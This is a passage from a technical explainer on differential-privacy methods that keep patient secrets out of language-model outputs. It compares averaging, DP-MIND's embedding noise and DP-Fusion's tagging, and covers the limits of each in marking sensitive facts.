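where ρ is a related privacy measure that converts to ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). The cost still grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but it falls with the square of the number of texts.

Vinod and colleagues tested the method with small models at ε = 10 and δ = 0.000001. On the discharge summaries, it matched the quality of the best earlier method with about an eighth of the computation. The private texts improved the output only modestly. On a measure of similarity to real summaries, the method scored about 71% to 74% with 8 to 16 runs per token, compared with 68.6% when the model read no private text.

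The patient's assistant has only one record, so B = 1 and averaging does not reduce that record's influence. For 2,000 tokens at the same ε and temperature 1, C would have to be about 0.04. Over 95% of the differences lie within about ±1, so clipping at 0.04 would remove most of what the record contributes. Averaging suits tasks that need information many patients have in common, but this assistant needs a fact about one patient.

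### Noise before the model reads anything

*DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) protects long documents from the company that runs the model. A program on the user's computer adds random noise to each word's embedding and replaces the word with the one nearest to the result. The outside model receives only the altered text, which it reads in chunks, keeping notes in a memory, before writing an answer. Because the noise is added to the input, the privacy loss does not grow with each reasoning token.

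The guarantee covers everything the outside model does, including its memory, its activations and any hidden trace, because a computation that uses only the altered text can't reveal more about the original than the altered text does. The guarantee is as strong for a trace of a million tokens as for an empty one. In the other methods, the model processes the original secret again for every token, so each token adds to the privacy loss.

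The guarantee is looser than ordinary differential privacy. For two words x and x′ at distance d, the probability of any result may differ by a factor of up to e^(εd), which is about 1,100 when ε = 7 and d = 1. Words with similar embeddings are therefore harder to tell apart than unrelated ones, and each further mention of the diagnosis adds its own εd to the exponent.

The noise also damages the text. At ε = 7, the answer contained the correct phrase for 76% of questions about 7,000-token documents and 59% for 1.8 million tokens. At ε = 6, the figures were 56% and 39%. Without DP-MIND's training and repair steps, the same base model scored 37% on the short documents at ε = 6.

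DP-MIND protects the patient from the model's provider, but not from someone who receives the final answer. The user's computer stores the words it replaced and restores them in that answer during the repair steps. If the assistant then emailed the answer to the employer, the email could include the diagnosis.

### Marking the secret

All of these guarantees depend on correctly separating secret from public information. The experts need the right domain labels. InvisibleInk protects whole reference texts, but not private details in the request that accompanies them. DP-MIND alters every word of the document, so nobody has to mark its private parts, but it sends the user's question unchanged, and a question such as "Does my diabetes entitle me to more leave?" would reveal the diagnosis.

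DP-Fusion depends most on marking, because its public run receives every unmarked token. Thareja and colleagues tested three automatic taggers on people's names in the court cases. The best missed 3.9% of the names and the worst missed 19.4%. When they used the best tagger for every kind of private detail, average attack success at the strict limit rose from about 27% with hand marking to 38.3%. Removing the tagged details before paraphrasing gave weaker protection, with attack success of 51.2%. The theorem doesn't explain DP-Fusion's advantage over removal, because the public run receives the same missed details in both methods.

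The calculated ε covers only the tokens the tagger marks, so it doesn't change if the tagger misses a sensitive one, such as a diagnosis. A designer should therefore mark too much rather than too little, because extra marking lowers the quality of the text but doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

Splitting related facts into separate groups also violates the theorem's assumption that revealing one group discloses nothing about another. If the diagnosis is in one group and insulin in a second, the private run for the second group includes the insulin but not the diagnosis, and the output can still reveal diabetes. Both facts belong in the same group. A medication list left unmarked isn't protected at all.

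Marks are even harder to place in a trace that already exists. Hiding only the sensitive parts of a trace from the public run would rely on detectors like those Ahrend and colleagues tested, but a phrase such as "given her condition, four weeks" contains no private item for them to find. Treating the entire trace as secret avoids this problem.

A secret may also be in the model's weights, where marking the context does not protect it. Flemings and colleagues compared two models of the same size, only one of which had trained on abstracts from the medical database PubMed. When both answered questions about such abstracts, the context had less influence on the PubMed-trained model (39 compared with 46), yet that model repeated large parts of the abstracts slightly more often. A small log-ratio shows that the output would have been similar without the marked text, possibly because the model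 had already learned its contents in training.
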